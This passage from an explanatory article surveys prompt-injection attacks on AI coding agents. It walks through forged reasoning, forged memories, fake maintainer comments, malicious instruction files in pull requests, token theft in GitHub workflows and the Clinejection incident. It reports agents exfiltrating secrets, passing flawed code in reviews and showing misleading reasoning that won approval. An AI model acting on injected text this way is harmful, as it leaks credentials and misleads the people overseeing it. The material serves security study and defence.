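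The request has roughly the same structure as Trail of Bits' attack, with a plausible feature, an unwanted addition and a reason for secrecy. But it needs no outside script or altered package, so restricting the agent's network access wouldn't stop it. The reward would be in the game's own code, which reviewers are more likely to read than a lock file, and they might well notice a disguised name. An automated scanner would be less likely to flag the reward, because code that awards points is normal in a game, and only someone who knows the rules can tell that this award is improper.

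The bot also makes it harder to tell who wrote the request. Nakibly and Babo suggest a filter that removes only outsiders' hidden text. If that filter checked which account filed the issue, it could let this request through, because the project's own bot filed it. The bot would need to label the player's words as an outsider's or strip the hidden text before filing the issue.

Nakibly and Babo do not report whether the project's agent wrote the reward into the game. No model complied in their replay, but coding agents often start by reading files, so a model that would have added the reward after its first response could have passed. The issue was still online on 10 November 2026.

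### What GitHub has changed

It is unclear whether GitHub has blocked Trail of Bits' method, which hid text in the markup for a picture. Trail of Bits mentions no reply from GitHub, and GitHub's later security pages don't mention the demonstration. The closest thing to a response is a November 2025 statement by Zhade that GitHub tries to remove text hidden by invisible characters or HTML tags before the agent reads an issue. If the filter works as described, it should cover this method. GitHub's documentation is less conclusive because its example is HTML comments, which GitHub was already removing when Trail of Bits carried out its attack.

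GitHub has also added automatic checks to its Copilot coding agent, which now scans the code it writes for security flaws and exposed credentials, looks up new packages in a database of known problems, and reviews its own work (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality*, 2025). These checks are on by default, but a repository's administrators can turn individual ones off (GitHub, *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools*, 2026). In June 2026, GitHub extended the security checks to other companies' agents, including Claude and Codex (GitHub, *Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026).

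The checks should catch many careless mistakes, but they are poorly suited to catching the Trail of Bits attack. A database of known problems won't list a package that an attacker altered yesterday, especially one that keeps the name of a legitimate package. A scan of the repository's code won't find a backdoor stored elsewhere. The automated review might flag a strange address in the lock file, but it might also treat the file as generated text and skip it, as a person would.

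Under other rules described in GitHub's documentation, only people with write access can set the agent to work, and the agent never receives comments from anyone else. It cannot merge its own pull request, and the person who requested the work cannot approve it. The last rule helps in projects that require a second person's approval, but many small open-source projects have a single maintainer and can hardly require that. None of these rules keeps the agent from reading an issue that a stranger wrote and a maintainer assigned to it.

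GitHub holds the maintainer responsible for this remaining risk. Its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report security flaws, excludes reports that an issue steered the agent within its own repository or that the agent proposed insecure code. "Copilot proposes; you decide," GitHub writes. A report can qualify if the agent reaches something outside the repository, or if its changes get past a review that the project requires. Under these rules, Khan's attack would still count as a vulnerability, but Trail of Bits' attack probably would not, because a maintainer approved the change.

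This is a reasonable way to run a bounty programme, since GitHub can't pay for every sentence that influences a model, but it is less convincing as an account of the risk. It relies on a review that Trail of Bits designed its attack to pass, and it assumes that a maintainer who approves a change has understood it. Khan also expects some developers to tire of approving Copilot's automated jobs and write a program to do it for them. GitHub already lets a project run those jobs without approval and set up automations that respond to strangers' issues. Both options are off by default, but a project that turned on the automations would no longer need a maintainer to assign the issue.

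GitHub now lets administrators restrict new issues to collaborators with write access. This would have stopped both Trail of Bits and Khan at the first step, but a project that uses the restriction would lose bug reports and feature requests from most of its users.

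## Why agents trust their own reasoning

The forged conversation in the Copilot demonstration relied on a model's tendency to carry on from whatever it appears to have decided. People often describe this tendency as agents trusting their own reasoning. "Trust" here means only that the agent acts on its reasoning text without checking it again, regardless of what the model believes.

The idea that agents trust their own reasoning combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that agents seldom re-examine a plan once it is in their reasoning text, and the second is that they can mistake someone else's text for their own reasoning. An agent could have either weakness without the other. An injection might still lead an agent that always recognised its own reasoning to write a bad plan, which it would then carry out. An agent might also confused its sources but still be fairly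 safe if it checked every plan before acting. Attackers do best when an agent has both weaknesses, because a forged plan then bypasses the stage at which the model might have refused.

### From a small request to a harmful one

*Breaking ReAct Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents re-examine their plans. The agents followed the cycle of thought, action and observation that Yao and colleagues described. The test cases came from InjecAgent, a public set in which a tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction. The main results cover 510 cases where the attacker wants a single harmful action, such as a money transfer. GPT-4o-mini simulated the tools by making up a realistic result for each call. An attack succeeded if the agent called the attacker's chosen tool with the right details.

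The researchers compared a plain injection with a "foot-in-the-door" attack, named after a 1966 psychology experiment on people who had first agreed to a small request. The attacker adds a harmless request, such as an arithmetic problem, to the harmful one. They also tried "thought injection", in which they wrote the harmful step into the agent's first thought and let the model continue. An outside attacker can't normally do this, because the surrounding software controls what goes into the reasoning role. The researchers used it to study what an agent does once its reasoning contains a harmful step.

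| Condition (success in %) | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o-mini | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain injection | 30.3 | 70.5 | 57.5 | 9.3 | 41.9 |
| Harmless request added (average of eight tools) | 66.2 | 91.6 | 93.8 | 54.1 | 76.4 |
| Plain injection, harmful step in the thought | 98.3 | 77.6 | 79.7 | 95.4 | 87.8 |
| Harmless request added, only that request in the thought | 96.4 | 96.5 | 95.9 | 83.3 | 93.0 |
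| Harmless request added, both steps in the thought | 99.2 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 95.4 | 97.1 |

GPT-4o-mini changed the most. It obeyed 9.3% of plain injections, but 95.4% once the harmful step was in its thought, so it must have done nearly all of its resisting while writing the thought. Mixtral behaved similarly. The two Llama models fit the claim less well, because they dropped the harmful step about a fifth of the time even after it was in their thought.

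Nakash and colleagues write that thought injection succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model, but this is true only when the attack also included the harmless request. They also report a 15-point gain when the harmless request calls for a tool the agent doesn't have, but that figure comes from the calculator alone. Across all eight tools, the gain was about 5 points, and both Llama models resisted this version slightly better than a plain injection.

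Their method understates the effect in one respect. They excluded replies that did not follow the agent's required format and said that the share of usable replies hardly varied, but for Llama 3.1 it rose from 51.2% with a plain injection to 88.8% with the harmless request. If unusable replies count as failed attacks, success on that model rises from roughly 36% to 81%, a much larger increase than the table shows.

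One proposed explanation is that developers train agents on examples in which every thought leads to a matching action, so the model learns to act on its thoughts. In some outputs that support this, the agent expressed doubts about the request in its thought and then carried it out anyway, so a developer can't assume that doubts in the reasoning text mean the agent will refuse.

The comparison with human psychology is weaker. Writing the harmless request before the harmful one raised attack success by 13.1 points, while having the agent perform the harmless request first raised it by only 4.6 points. If the agent behaved like a person who has already done a small favour, performing the harmless request first should have had the larger effect.

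Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) published the work in the findings of a computational linguistics conference in April 2025, and they repeat in the abstract that an agent "seldom re-evaluates its actions". The table's figures come from the 2024 version. All four models are old by now, and none was trained to reason at length before acting, as later models were. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances both to notice a bad step and to adopt one.

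### Reflection before acting

If a plan is hard to stop once it is in the agent's thought, the natural place to check it is between the thought and the action. Nakash and colleagues tried three such checks.

The simplest defense was to prompt the agent to reflect on the safety of each thought. This made little difference to foot-in-the-door attacks, and plain injections against GPT-4o-mini succeeded slightly more often with it (11.6%) than without it (9.3%). The model was checking its own bad plan with the attacker's text still in its context.

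In the other two checks, a separate model, Llama 3.1 70B, reviewed the agent's thought. When it checked only for signs of hesitation, it raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless thoughts, but foot-in-the-door attacks still succeeded in 62.0% to 85.6% of cases. When it assessed whether going ahead was safe and appropriate, the success rate fell from 65.5–96.0% with no check to 2.0–12.7%, but it also stopped 16% of the harmless thoughts.

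The reflector's 16% false alarm rate applies to each thought it checks. If the errors were independent, an attack-free run with ten checks would have an 83% chance of at least one false alarm. The true figure may be lower because errors within one task probably cluster. GPT-4o also wrote the harmless thoughts used to measure the rate, and these may not resemble real ones. Even so, a coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls for one request, and a developer who gets an alarm on most tasks will soon approve them without reading, as Nakash and colleagues warn. Each check also needs an extra model call.

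The researchers did not test the reflectors against thought injection because they expected a harmful thought to trigger an alarm by itself. They also did not run adaptive tests, in which the attacker revises the injection to get past the reflector. The low attack success rates therefore apply only to attackers who don't know about the check.

### A probe for perceived roles

Ye and colleagues studied the other claim, that models mistake outside text for their own reasoning. They needed a way to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text, regardless of its label.

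As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which encodes information about that token in its context. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one property from the hidden state. In ordinary conversations, text labelled as reasoning also sounds like reasoning. A probe trained on them to identify roles might therefore learn to recognise the style, and nobody could tell from its scores whether it had learned anything about the label.

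The researchers took passages of web text that did not come from conversations and put each one under all five role labels in turn. They added random filler so that the passages began at matching positions. Since the words were also identical in every version, any consistent difference between the hidden states had to come from the label. The researchers trained on about 1,250 such sequences for each model.

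The probe is a multinomial logistic regression. If $h_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$, and the probe has learned weights $w_r$ and a constant $b_r$ for each role $r$, it calculates

$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h_t + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'}}}.$$

The probability for the reasoning role, or chain of thought, is the token's "CoTness":

$$\text{CoTness}(t) = P(\text{CoT} \mid h_t).$$

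Ye and colleagues define "Userness", "Toolness" and so on in the same way.

The researchers first applied the probe to a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's downloadable model. With the correct labels, the reasoning passages had an average CoTness of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the answers. Without any labels, the reasoning passages still scored 83%. When they labeled the whole conversation as user text, the same passages scored 85%, with a Userness of only 2%.

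This result is surprising because the probe was trained only on labels on neutral text, with no examples of reasoning style. It could respond to the style only if sounding like reasoning changes the hidden state in much the same way as a reasoning label does.

A larger test used 200 conversations and four downloadable models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers put the conversations under the tool label, where a command hidden in a web page or an issue would also appear. The users' messages still had a Userness of 76% to 88% and a Toolness below 20%. This test covered text in the style of users and of answers, while the figures for mislabelled reasoning come from gpt-oss-20b.

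### Forged reasoning

If a model recognises its own reasoning by style, an attacker can forge that reasoning by copying the style. Ye and colleagues call this "CoT Forgery" and tested it on an agent that could run shell commands. The agent's task was to summarise a web page, and its folder contained a file of secrets. They made two versions of each of 100 Wikipedia pages, both with a hidden command to upload the file. The second version also hid a paragraph, written in the model's reasoning style, which concluded that the upload was allowed.

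When the command appeared alone, five of the six OpenAI models attempted the upload in 0% to 2% of runs, and gpt-oss-20b did so in 26%. With the forged reasoning added, the rates for all six rose to between 56% and 70%. These rates include attempts that failed for technical reasons, so they measure how often the agents obeyed rather than how often the file left the machine.

In one run, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. The agent first noted in its reasoning that it must not upload secrets, but then accepted the forged paragraph's conclusion and uploaded them. It behaved like the hesitant agents that Nakash and colleagues saw, except that here the argument for going ahead came from outside the agent.

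The forgeries' success depended much more on their wording than on the quality of their argument. In a separate test with 313 harmful chat requests, forgeries with a plausible excuse succeeded 63% of the time, and those with an absurd one, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time. When another model rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the reasoning style, success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing one characteristic two-word phrase cut the success rate from 61% to 42%.

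The tests of excuses and style used chat requests, in which the attacker is the user and wants forbidden information. Nobody has shown a drop of the same size for agents that read a forged paragraph in a tool result, although style probably matters there too.

### What the confusion explains

Ye and colleagues conclude that role confusion causes prompt injection. Their results support parts of this chain more strongly than others.

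| Result | What the researchers varied | Models | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success fell from 61% to 10% | The style of the forged reasoning | Six OpenAI models, in chat | Style causes success |
| CoTness of the forged text fell from 79% to 29% | The same | gpt-oss-20b, in chat | Style changes the hidden state |
| Success rose from 9% to 90% from the lowest to the highest CoTness | The same, over 626 attempts | gpt-oss-20b, in chat | CoTness predicts success |
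| Success rose from 2% to 70% from the lowest to the highest Userness | The text around a fixed command, over 1,000 attempts | gpt-oss-20b, as an agent | Userness predicts success |

The first two results are experimental. When the researchers changed the style of the text, both the success rate and the hidden state changed. However, a model did the rewriting, and it may also have changed other things, such as how forceful the text sounded.

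The other two results are correlations. In the agent test, the researchers placed the same file-upload command in 212 different frames. Some frames labeled the text as coming from the user, some labeled it as coming from a tool, and others gave no source. The probe measured Userness on the command alone. Because frames naming the user might be better attacks regardless of what happens inside the model, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that also included the role each frame declared. Userness still had a coefficient of 6.01, so among frames that declared the same role, a rise of ten percentage points multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

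This makes the objection less likely, but a frame could still affect the hidden state and the agent's obedience separately. Ye and colleagues changed only the text. To show that the confusion itself makes the agent obey, researchers would have to change the hidden state directly while keeping the text the same, and see whether the agent's behavior changed.

A model might also identify the source correctly and still follow the instructions. The researchers argue against this because the excuses were so absurd that a model that had identified them as a stranger's should have rejected them. That is a good argument, but the probe can't settle the question. Its probabilities must add up to 100%, so a high Userness forces a low Toolness even if the hidden state also records that a tool supplied the text. The scores shifted a little when the researchers changed the label, so some trace of it survives.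 Perhaps the model represents the text as coming from both the user and a tool, and acts on the wrong source.

Researchers could test whether a model retains the true label by training a second probe to recover that label from text whose style contradicts it. If the probe succeeded, suppliers could concentrate on training models to act on the label. If it failed, training a model to obey labels would accomplish little, because the model would not retain them.

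Perception is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In another test, gpt-oss-20b received contradictory instructions from the system and the user, and the probe's scores were used to predict which one it would follow. The predictions scored 0.74 on an accuracy measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which leaves a good deal of the model's obedience unexplained.

The evidence from hidden states covers only the four downloadable models, which have 20 to 120 billion parameters. Outsiders can't read GPT-5's hidden states, so the evidence for it comes from its behaviour. Forged reasoning also worked in 74% to 92% of tests on GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and Minimax-M2, so the weakness isn't limited to OpenAI's models. Ye and colleagues expect suppliers to train their models to spot forged reasoning, and the success rates may already be out of date.

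They also warn that such training has a drawback. A model that can't distinguish forged reasoning from its own by source would have to treat both as suspect, but reasoning is useful only if the model acts on its conclusions. The false alarms from the reflection check show a similar trade-off.

### Forged memories

Some agents keep notes from one task to the next. When a new task begins, the software searches the notes and adds the most relevant ones to the context. These often record what the agent decided before and why. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, July 2026) examines what happens when an attacker adds false records to the notes.

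The main example is an agent that must validate patient records before importing them into a clinical database. The attacker stores three notes claiming that an earlier system already checked the records, then ten more that cite the notes before them as precedent. None of the notes contains an instruction to skip anything. When a genuine request arrives, the software retrieves the notes and the agent imports the records without validating them.

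Each result comes from 50 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the agent acted safely on a task with an empty memory and unsafely on the same task with the forged notes. The attack on the patient-record agent succeeded in every trial with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded in 52% of trials on a question-answering agent and 48% on a shopping agent.

Karamchandani and colleagues attribute the difference to competing evidence. The question-answering agent could see passages from its search and the shopping agent could see product listings, but the patient-record agent saw nothing that contradicted the notes. For a coding agent, failing tests might expose a false note that the code works, but probably nothing would contradict a false note that somebody had already reviewed a new package.

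It is less clear whether the agents obeyed because the notes seemed to be their own. The forged notes carried metadata that named the agent as the source and marked them as verified, but the researchers did not test the same notes attributed to someone else. Their results show that agents act on false records of finished work, but perhaps any convincing record would have had the same effect. In this respect the experiment is weaker than that of Ye and colleagues, who kept the argument the same and changed the style.

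The attack also assumes that the attacker can write to the agent's memory, for example through a compromised plugin, a store that several users share, or an insider. That access is much harder to get than a GitHub account. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes an easier method that works when all users share one memory. The attacker sends the agent queries worded so that it produces misleading reasoning steps and stores them itself. The agent later retrieves those steps when it handles another user's query.

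Defences that check stored notes against each other do badly against forged notes. A-MemGuard, which flags notes that disagree with the majority, had no effect on the patient-record attack because the forged notes had become the majority. Karamchandani and colleagues built a filter that looks for signs of forgery before a note enters the store, such as a claim of more earlier runs than the store contains. It cut the attack's success rate to 0% on the patient-record and shopping agents and to 6% on the question-answering agent, and it rejected none of 326 genuine notes. However, they had compiled its list of suspicious phrases from their own attack, and the filter gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew the filter and paraphrased the notes.

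### How far into a run the injection appears

An agent that tends to follow through on its reasoning is vulnerable to a forged plan, but a genuine plan might also make it harder to divert once it is well into the user's task.

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, May 2026) supports this less than its success rates suggest, because the agent had often finished before it reached the injected instruction. Rashidi tested GPT-4o-mini on 20 office tasks, such as finding the week's meetings, and put the attacker's instruction in the result of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool call. The attack's success rate was 60% at the first call, 20% at the second, 10% at the third, and 0% at the fourth and fifth.

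| Tool call whose result carried the injection | Followed | Reached but not followed | Never reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 |

No task needed more than three tools, so an injection in the fourth or fifth result could only reach an agent that made unnecessary calls. Among the runs that reached the injection, the agent followed it in 12 of 18 at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second, 2 of 7 at the third and none of 5 after that. The decline is consistent with a plan under way giving some protection, but there are far too few runs to establish this. The tasks long enough to reach a later injection also differed from the rest, and many involved opening files. Rashidi attributes the drop after the first position mainly to agents finishing early.

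Based on these results, Rashidi suggests cleaning only the first tool result, which would have stopped 12 of the 18 successful attacks. This could help an assistant that answers after one or two lookups, but it would do little to protect a coding agent, which may read untrusted text at any point in a run of hundreds of tool calls. In the 0DIN demonstration, for instance, the harmful instruction appeared in an error message after the setup had begun.

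Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed an injection on the same tasks. When the injection was in the first tool result, the model answered 9 of the 20 requests without calling any tool, so it never saw the attacker's text in those runs. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and did not obey the injection. About half of its apparent advantage over GPT-4o-mini at that position therefore came from skipping tool calls. The rest looks like resistance to the injection, though with only 20 runs at each position, the attack's true success rate could be as high as 16%.

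### False facts without a command

The forged notes about patient records contained no command, so a model's training to ignore commands in outside text did not apply to them. The same approach works without access to the agent's memory. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) call it "agent data injection" in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*.

Their starting point is that a single tool result mixes facts supplied by a service with text that anybody can write. When an agent fetches the comments on an issue, GitHub supplies each author's name and role, and the author supplies the comment. If $I$ is the agent's instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data, $D_U$ the untrusted data and $D_A$ the attacker's addition, an ordinary injected command works when

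$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I \Vert D_A, (D_T, D_U)),$$

where $\Vert$ means that one text contains the other. The model behaves almost as though the attacker's text were part of its instructions. In agent data injection, it behaves almost as though that text were part of the trusted data:

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \Vert D_A, D_U)).$$

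Suppose the calendar developer, as a sensible precaution, tells the agent to apply only a fix that a maintainer has recommended in the comments. A stranger then posts a comment, part of which copies the tool's format for listing comments so that it looks like a separate comment by a maintainer. A conventional program would still treat the text as one comment, because it recognises only exact markers between fields. A language model reads the format approximately and can accept an imperfect imitation. If it does, the agent runs the stranger's command as the maintainer's recommended fix, in line with the developer's instruction.

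Choi and colleagues made this attack work on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In a second attack on the same three agents, a pull request's description imitated an earlier tool call by the agent and included a harmless code change as the supposed result. The agent reviewed the harmless change, treated its job as done and merged the real, malicious change. This is close to forged reasoning, since the attacker fabricates an earlier action by the agent, and a model that could reliably distinguish its own output from other text would resist it. The forged maintainer comment is harder to deal with because real and forged comments both arrive as tool output, so a model could assign every role correctly and still get the author wrong.

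Across six models, imitated markers worked 31.3% to 43.3% of the time in JSON, a common data format, and 33.3% to 100% of the time in descriptions of web pages. Against agents with existing defences, injected commands succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests, while injected data succeeded in 50.0% in the attacker's best case. The attacker has to know the format that the agent's tools use, but the GitHub tools in these tests are open source.

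*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) described attacks through data without explicit instructions 16 months before Choi and colleagues presented them as a new category. In one example, a user asks an agent to email some news, and the article it finds contains a phishing link. Choi and colleagues' new contributions are the method of forging the fields that an agent relies on to decide whom to believe, and the demonstration that it works on widely used products.

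An agent that reviewed its plan before acting would probably still miss these attacks, because the plan to apply the maintainer's fix is sound and only the maintainer's identity is false. Choi and colleagues expect any check that compares the agent's action with the user's request to fail too, because the two match. One partial remedy is to make trusted values unpredictable. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, resisted a related attack that substitutes one button for another, because it gave each button a random identifier that the attacker could not guess. Choi and colleagues found that randomisation suits only some data formats.

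All three coding agents asked the developer for approval before running the command or merging the change. But the reasoning they displayed attributed the forged comment to the maintainer or described the fake review as complete, so a developer who relied on it would have had good reason to approve. The developer could have found out who really wrote the comment by opening the issue on GitHub.

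## What a hijacked agent can do in a build pipeline

In the Trail of Bits attack, a maintainer had to assign the issue to the agent and later approve its code. Agents that label issues or review pull requests often need neither step. They run in the project's build pipeline, on a temporary machine that holds some of the project's credentials, and usually nobody watches the session.

A GitHub workflow file names an event, such as a new issue, and lists the steps that a machine called a runner carries out when the event occurs. Microsoft (2026) points out that GitHub designed this system for fixed routines such as running tests and deploying builds. Unlike a test script, which takes the same steps regardless of the issue's text, an agent chooses its steps after reading the issue.

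Suppose the calendar project uses an agent to label new issues. When a stranger opens an issue, GitHub starts a runner, which downloads the repository. The runner then puts the issue's title and text into a prompt and starts the agent with the tools the workflow file allows. The job also has a short-lived GitHub token and a paid API key for the model. If the agent follows an instruction in the issue, the attacker can have it read these credentials and post them in a comment. The attacker could then change the program if a credential has write access to the code, or send users a new version without changing the repository if it can publish packages.

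GitHub offers some protection by normally withholding a project's stored secrets from jobs triggered by a pull request from a fork, an outsider's copy of the repository. But an agent can't run without a key to its model, so projects that want automatic reviews of outsiders' work have a reason to choose a trigger that supplies the secrets.

In September 2026, GitHub's code search found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 that mention Google's. Most are probably not open to strangers. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes a program that traces strangers' text from issues, comments and pull request descriptions to an agent's prompt and on to sensitive steps. It flagged 519 possible flaws in 13,392 workflows, and the researchers confirmed that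 attackers could exploit 496 of them. Even if each flaw was in a different workflow, less than 4% of the workflows were affected. But the program looked for text that arrives with the event, so it could miss instructions in files that a pull request brings in.

### GitInject's attacks on live workflows

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) attacked real workflows running on GitHub. For each run, their software created a public repository, added a workflow with its source files and secrets, and submitted a malicious issue or pull request. When the job ended, it checked through GitHub's API whether, for example, a token had appeared in a comment, then deleted the repository. The researchers owned every repository and key involved, so the tests harmed nobody.

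The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows built around agents from Anthropic (two workflows), OpenAI, Google and Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent. Some attacks didn't apply to every workflow. Of the 23 combinations of attack and workflow that remained, 15 worked on at least one model. The researchers ran each attack five times per model, and on GitHub the five runs always gave the same result. They used the providers' published configurations, except that they changed the trigger in Google's workflow so that pull requests from forks could reach the project's secrets. Google documents this option with a security warning.

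The most serious attacks used instruction files. When a workflow reviews a pull request, its checkout step usually downloads the project as it would look after the merge, including any CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md file the pull request adds. The agent's software loads that file from the working folder as project guidance before the model reads the pull request. Anthropic's action even includes an instruction to "always read and follow" it. The software doesn't check whether a maintainer has accepted the file, so a stranger can submit code along with the rules the agent is given for reviewing it.

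In one attack, the pull request added a module that checks secret tokens on a website. The module's comparison took slightly longer when more characters matched, so someone who measured the response times could work out a valid token. The pull request also added an instruction file, which said that a separate security team reviewed such comparisons and that the agent should not flag them. Claude reported the flaw when the file was absent, but when it was present, Claude wrote that the comparison was handled appropriately and raised only points unrelated to security. The attack depends on a maintainer relying on the review, and the attacker needs no credential or command.

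The table shows how many of the attacks worked on each model by each route. It leaves out the Cline workflow and the attacks that only run up costs.

| Model | Attacks in pull request or issue text | Attacks in an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
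| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack placed in the text of issues and pull requests, but only two resisted the attacks in instruction files. Wording doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also tested identical payloads in both places, and among the seven models that obeyed instruction files, the payload worked only in the file in ten of fourteen comparisons. Twenty paraphrases of two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 all succeeded in the file and all failed in the pull request's description.

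Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were the newest models tested from their makers, so a model can apparently learn to resist even this kind of attack. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model tested, followed the instructions in both files. Two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend. Five failed attempts also don't prove that a model is safe, since an attack that works up to 43% of the time could plausibly fail five times in a row.

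The problem also extends beyond GitHub. The researchers rebuilt two of the Claude attacks on GitLab, a rival code-hosting site, and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Attacks using the instruction file worked in all five runs on each site. On Hugging Face, the token theft also worked from the pull request's description, which had failed on GitHub and GitLab.

### The credential in the working folder

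The checkout step uses the job's GitHub token to download the repository. By default it also saves the token for later steps, and in the OpenAI workflow it saved the token in a settings file inside the project folder. The token is encoded, but anyone who has the file can decode it.

The researchers found this only after three simpler attempts failed. The sandbox around the agent hid the environment variable that held the token and blocked connections to outside servers. But the agent could still read the project's files, so an injected request to look up the setting and include the result in the review was enough to get a live token posted on GitHub. Blocking the network didn't help, because the attacker could read the token in the agent's comment.

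GPT-4o-mini posted the token when the request was in the pull request's description. GPT-5 refused that request but posted the token when the request came from an instruction file. Adding one line to the workflow file stops the checkout step from saving the token, and in the researchers' tests the agent was just as useful with that change.

The setting doesn't protect other credentials. Google's software withholds the Gemini key from programs the agent starts, but the agent's own process still has it. All three Gemini models recovered the key when told to in an instruction file, but none did when the same request was in the pull request's description.

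An attacker can also waste the project's money. The researchers filled a pull request's description to GitHub's size limit and asked for a very long answer. A reply cost the owner $1.11, and a refusal still cost $0.32 because the model had to read the text. This worked on all four providers' agents, including Claude Opus 4.7, which had resisted every other attack in the table. A hundred such pull requests would cost between $32 and $111, a much smaller harm than a stolen publishing token.

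Isbarov and colleagues tested only workflows that start without a maintainer's approval. GitHub can require approval before an outsider's pull request starts a workflow, but once a maintainer approves the run, the agent is exposed to the same attacks. The researchers reported the flaws to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and waited an agreed period before publishing, so some of the attacks may no longer work.

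### Why simulated tests missed these attacks

Most tests of prompt injection don't run a real pipeline. When the model issues a command, the test software returns an invented result. Isbarov and colleagues compared the live results of 69 attack channels on GitHub with the predictions of three simulators. Each channel combined an injection task, a model and a job such as reviewing code. Fourteen channels worked on GitHub and 55 failed.

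| Simulator | Missed, of the 14 that worked | Wrongly predicted to work, of the 55 that failed | Agreement with live results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 (71.4%) | 8 (14.5%) | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 (100%) | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 (100%) | 0 | 79.7% |

The last column is misleading. InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched the live results more often than AgentDojo did only because they predicted that every attack would fail, and most did.

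Several of the misses occurred because the simulated machine had no saved token, so a model that followed the attacker's instructions and looked for one found nothing, and the simulator recorded a failed attack. The errors in the other direction occurred because the simulators had no sandbox or network block to stop an attack the model attempted.

The 71.4% is not AgentDojo's general error rate. The researchers built ten tasks for the comparison and chose six of them because they depend on things that only a real runner has. They also note that these simulators weren't designed for build pipelines. The figure is based on only 14 successful channels, so its uncertainty range is 45% to 88%. The comparison does show that a good score in such a simulator is little evidence that an agent's pipeline is safe.

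Live tests can also rule out attacks that seem plausible. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate ideas, one of which was to hide instructions in the log of a failed test, where a repair agent would read them. In all five attempts from the repository owner's account, the agent moved a release label to code that nobody had reviewed. When the researchers tried the attack from an outsider's account, the workflow never started, because it checks a field that GitHub leaves empty for pull requests from forks.

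### Clinejection

In February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. Eight days earlier, Adnan Khan, who had found the late-edit flaw in Copilot, had described a way to steal the credentials needed to publish the tool.

Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) describes an agent that Cline's developers added on 21 December 2025 to sort new issues. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 through Anthropic's action, responded to anyone with a GitHub account, and could run shell commands. The workflow inserted the issue's title directly into the prompt. Khan wrote a title that looked like a tool's error message and included an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. A package can run a script during installation, so the agent had no chance to inspect the script first. In Khan's copy of the repository, the agent installed the package in every test, although he doesn't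 say how many tests he ran.

Cline had limited the agent's GitHub token, which could edit issues but couldn't change code or publish anything. Khan found a way around this limit using the cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded packages so that jobs don't have to fetch them again. The triage job shared a cache with the nightly job that published Cline's test releases. An attacker who controlled the triage machine could overfill the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine entries, and then put altered packages in their place. That night, the publishing job would load the altered packages on a machine that held the publishing tokens. Those tokens could also publish ordinary releases of Cline, which had recently announced five million installations.

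Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no substantive answer to three further messages, and published on 9 February. Rizwan (2026), writing for Cline in *Post-mortem*, says the company removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. The next day, an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to have working Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced them all.

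On 17 February, someone used the live token to publish version 2.3.0. The only change besides the version number was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. The release stayed up for about eight hours, and the security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Whoever had the token could have published malware instead, but a researcher at Endor Labs quoted in The Hacker News (2026) considered the impact of this release low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the script didn't start its background service.

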